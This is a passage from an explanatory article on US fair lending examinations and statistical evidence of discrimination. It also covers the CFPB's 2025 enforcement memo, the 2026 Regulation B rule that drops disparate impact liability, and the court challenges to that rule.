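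Examiners also record how much help each applicant received. In an example from the FDIC procedures, a bank approved one applicant after counting short-term overtime pay, which lowered the applicant's debt ratio to 42%. It denied a minority applicant with a ratio of 46%, which would have been 41% if the bank had counted overtime for that applicant too. In a regression using the recorded ratios, the higher debt ratio would appear to explain the denial. Examiners can see from the files that the denied applicant was slightly better qualified and that the debt ratio was an unreliable control because the bank's unequal help had affected it.

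Files can also help to clear a bank, as Dietrich's study showed, by revealing legitimate reasons that the data omit.

### Testing the lender's explanation

Examiners ask the bank to explain each overlap. The bank may cite a difference between the two applicants or "some factor not captured in the application". This is the omitted variable argument applied to individual applicants, and examiners can often test it by checking how the bank treated other applicants.

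| Bank's explanation | Evidence that examiners look for |
|---|---|
| The approved applicant was an existing customer | Minority applicants also benefited from being customers, or White applicants lost out because they were not |
| One branch is stricter than another | Each branch was consistent with both groups, and both served similar proportions of minority applicants |
| The bank could not have sold the loan to investors | The investors' written requirement, and no approvals of loans with the same problem |
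| It was a close call | Different strengths and weaknesses that underwriters could reasonably weigh differently |
| The underwriter had a gut feeling | A specific fact or event that caused it, which the bank did not apply selectively |

Some factors are too unusual to check for consistency. Examiners can still accept one if the file confirms it, a prudent lender would consider it, and nothing suggests that the bank applied it only to some groups. If the explanation depends on something outside the file, examiners can ask their agency for permission to contact the customer.

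Examiners should not supply an explanation themselves. A credit problem they notice in a denied applicant's file counts only if the bank clearly relied on it when it denied the application, because a factor that did not affect the decision cannot explain it.

A good explanation for an overlap may not explain the regression gap. Suppose a bank shows that one branch is stricter with everyone and that both branches serve the same proportion of minority applicants. The stricter branch could explain why two similar people received different decisions, but it could not produce an average gap between the groups, because applicants from both groups were equally likely to face it.

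Case-by-case explanations can also remove too much of a gap. When a bank attributes an average price difference to risk or cost, examiners ask about the White borrowers with the lowest rates and the minority borrowers with the highest. If the reasons are legitimate, the examiners remove those loans and recalculate the averages. Suppose 100 White borrowers pay an average of 6.0% and 100 Black borrowers pay 6.2%. Removing ten White borrowers who paid 5.5% and ten Black borrowers who paid 6.7% shrinks the gap from 0.20 to 0.09 percentage points. But the examiners didn't ask about White borrowers with high rates or Black borrowers with low ones. If the bank had equally good reasons for those rates, the recalculation would exaggerate how much of the gap is legitimate.

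### What a file review cannot find

Loan files include only what someone recorded. If a loan officer coached White applicants by phone and kept no notes, the files would show stronger applications from White applicants but no sign that they got more help. The files also leave out people who gave up before applying.

Even complete files may not show which applicants suffered discrimination. The lender in the earlier example, which guesses from group membership, denies 22 of every 100 applicants from group B but would have denied only 16 if it had treated them like group A. Six of the 22 lost a loan because of their group, but if the lender's decisions are otherwise unpredictable, no examiner can tell which six. Comparing files works better when a bank has clear standards and breaks them for some people.

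### The CFPB's 2025 memo

In April 2025 the CFPB's chief legal officer told staff not to pursue redlining or bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence", on stray remarks, or on the two combined (Paoletta, 2025, *2025 Supervision and Enforcement Priorities*). Staff were to pursue only cases with "proven actual intentional racial discrimination" and identified victims, and to seek maximum penalties in them. He also told staff to halve the number of examinations and other supervisory events and to leave more work to the states. These instructions applied to the CFPB, not to other bank regulators, state authorities or private plaintiffs.

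One argument for the restriction is that it protects lenders from false findings. A lender that considers only payment records can still show a statistically significant gap, and a regulator that treated the gap as proof of discrimination would punish the lender for lawful decisions.

The opposing argument is that the memo removes the evidence most cases rely on. Loan officers rarely write down that they considered race, so a pattern across many decisions may be the first sign of discrimination and sometimes the only strong one. According to the FDIC procedures, agencies routinely use statistics in these examinations, and a difference in treatment can be direct discrimination even without prejudice or conscious intent to discriminate.

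The ban on cases based solely on statistics is defensible. A regulator that followed the full examination sequence would also have compared files and tested the bank's explanations, so it would seldom need to bring such a case. The requirements for proven intent and identified victims are harder to defend. Regulators investigate to find proof, so it makes little sense to require it before they begin. And when a lender guesses about applicants from their group membership, a regulator might be unable to name any victims.

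### When the missing factor is neutral

Suppose a bank favours applicants who already have an account with it, and the regression omits account status. The bank denies 10% of account holders and 40% of everyone else, whatever their race. If 40% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants have accounts, the bank denies 28% of White applicants and 34% of Black applicants. Adding account status to the regression would remove the six-point gap.

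A preference for applicants who already have an account with the bank is a good defence to a claim of direct discrimination, unless the bank adopted it because of race. Under the effects test, the defence depends on whether the preference is justified. Having an account might help to predict repayment, perhaps because the bank can see the customer's income and spending. If it does not, the preference keeps some Black applicants from getting loans without making the bank's lending safer.

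| Cause of the six-point gap | If only direct discrimination counts | If the effects test also applies |
|---|---|---|
| The bank used race | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Account preference that predicts repayment | Lawful | Lawful, unless a less harmful rule would work as well |
| Account preference with no business justification | Lawful, unless adopted because of race | Unlawful |
| Unknown | Depends on whether the evidence points to race | Same, because an effects claim needs a specific policy |

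Under the FDIC procedures, examiners turn to the guidance on disparate impact if a bank attributes unequal results to a neutral policy, such as refusing loans on homes below a certain value. They look for a specific policy that causes the unequal result, then ask whether a business need justifies it and whether a less harmful alternative exists. A raw gap in HMDA data is not enough, because examiners usually cannot trace it to one policy.

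A lender that defends itself against a direct claim could therefore help to create an effects claim. The plaintiffs in the Wells Fargo case had a residual gap but could not connect it to a policy. A bank that defended itself by saying it preferred existing customers would have identified the policy for them.

If only direct discrimination counts, a regulator has less reason to ask whether the preference is justified, and the case can depend on whether the gap reflects race or the missing factor. An error about the cause then matters more, because under the effects test, a regulator that wrongly suspected the bank of using race could still discover an unjustified rule.

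### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in all kinds of lending. It had recognised the effects test since 1977. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, reversed this interpretation. Under the new text, the Act forbids neutral practices only when a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. A lender that avoided a neighbourhood because Black families lived there would still break the law, but someone would have to prove that motive.

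The CFPB relied mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which makes it unlawful to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other attributes. The Act lacks phrases like "otherwise adversely affect" an employee or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which appear in other laws and which the Supreme Court has read as covering the effects of an action.

Opponents replied that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the case that established disparate impact. They also cited a 1976 Senate report that named *Griggs* as a guide and left courts and agencies "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The report is clear evidence of what its drafters wanted, but Congress did not put that sentence in the Act, and the CFPB gave the Act's wording more weight.

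The Fair Housing Act is a closer comparison because it has a separate section on home loans. That section has no phrase about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that it allows disparate impact claims. According to the CFPB, the Court relied partly on the section's exemption for property appraisers, which would have been pointless if only direct discrimination counted. The CFPB found no such exemption in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. That difference is relevant, but the Court's explanation was so brief that a judge could reasonably decide either way on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims.

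The CFPB also argued that fear of effects claims could lead lenders to consider race when they design their policies, which might raise constitutional problems. It worried that lenders would avoid new methods that could expand credit. Opponents answered that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders balancing outcomes by race. They added that, unlike a university admission, a loan to one person does not take a place from someone else. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most opposed to the change, but adopted the rule as proposed.

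One lender group asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish direct discrimination. The CFPB declined and left the question to the courts. Paoletta's restriction therefore limits only which cases the CFPB chooses to pursue, and a judge could still find a regression persuasive in a case brought by someone else.

The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants so that it covers only spoken or written words and visual images. The old official commentary also covered "acts or practices". Opponents argue that the change will make it easier to market loans mainly in White neighbourhoods, according to Good Morning America.

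### The lawsuits

Two fair housing organisations and two consultancies challenged the rule in federal court in Washington on 27 May 2026. The consultancies have a financial interest, since they sell fair lending analysis and say they have lost work because of the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the rule contradicts the Act and that the CFPB gave no adequate reason for abandoning a 50-year-old interpretation. It also objects to the 32-day comment period, which included Thanksgiving, and disputes the authority of the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought.

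The complaint cites bills from 1995 and 1997 that would have barred the use of disparate impact statistics without further evidence of intent. Congress rejected both, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that the Act already allowed such claims. This is weak evidence, since members of Congress can oppose a bill for many reasons.

The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and the rule took effect on 21 July (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, so the rule will probably stay in force at least until then. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

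On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed another case in federal court in Massachusetts. Law360 covered the case in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The plaintiffs' side also uses a residual gap as evidence. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) lists among its examples of "ongoing discrimination" that lenders still deny applicants of colour more often, regardless of credit score, income, loan size and other factors. An unrecorded factor could explain some or all of this gap. The gap also gives little direct support to the argument for keeping the effects test, because controlling for credit scores leaves out any harm that the scores themselves cause.

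### Where the effects test still applies

The CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home. Because the Supreme Court interpreted the Act itself in *Inclusive Communities*, a federal agency cannot overturn that decision by withdrawing its regulations. Some state laws also allow disparate impact claims, and the CFPB acknowledges that lenders must still comply with those laws.

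The change therefore matters most for car loans, credit cards and small business loans. An applicant rejected for a mortgage because of the bank's account preference could still challenge it under the Fair Housing Act, but an applicant rejected for a car loan might have to rely on state law or persuade a federal court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. President Trump's order against disparate impact liability makes federal enforcement unlikely in either case, which leaves most of these claims to states and private plaintiffs. They would first have to discover the preference without being able to send examiners to read the bank's files.
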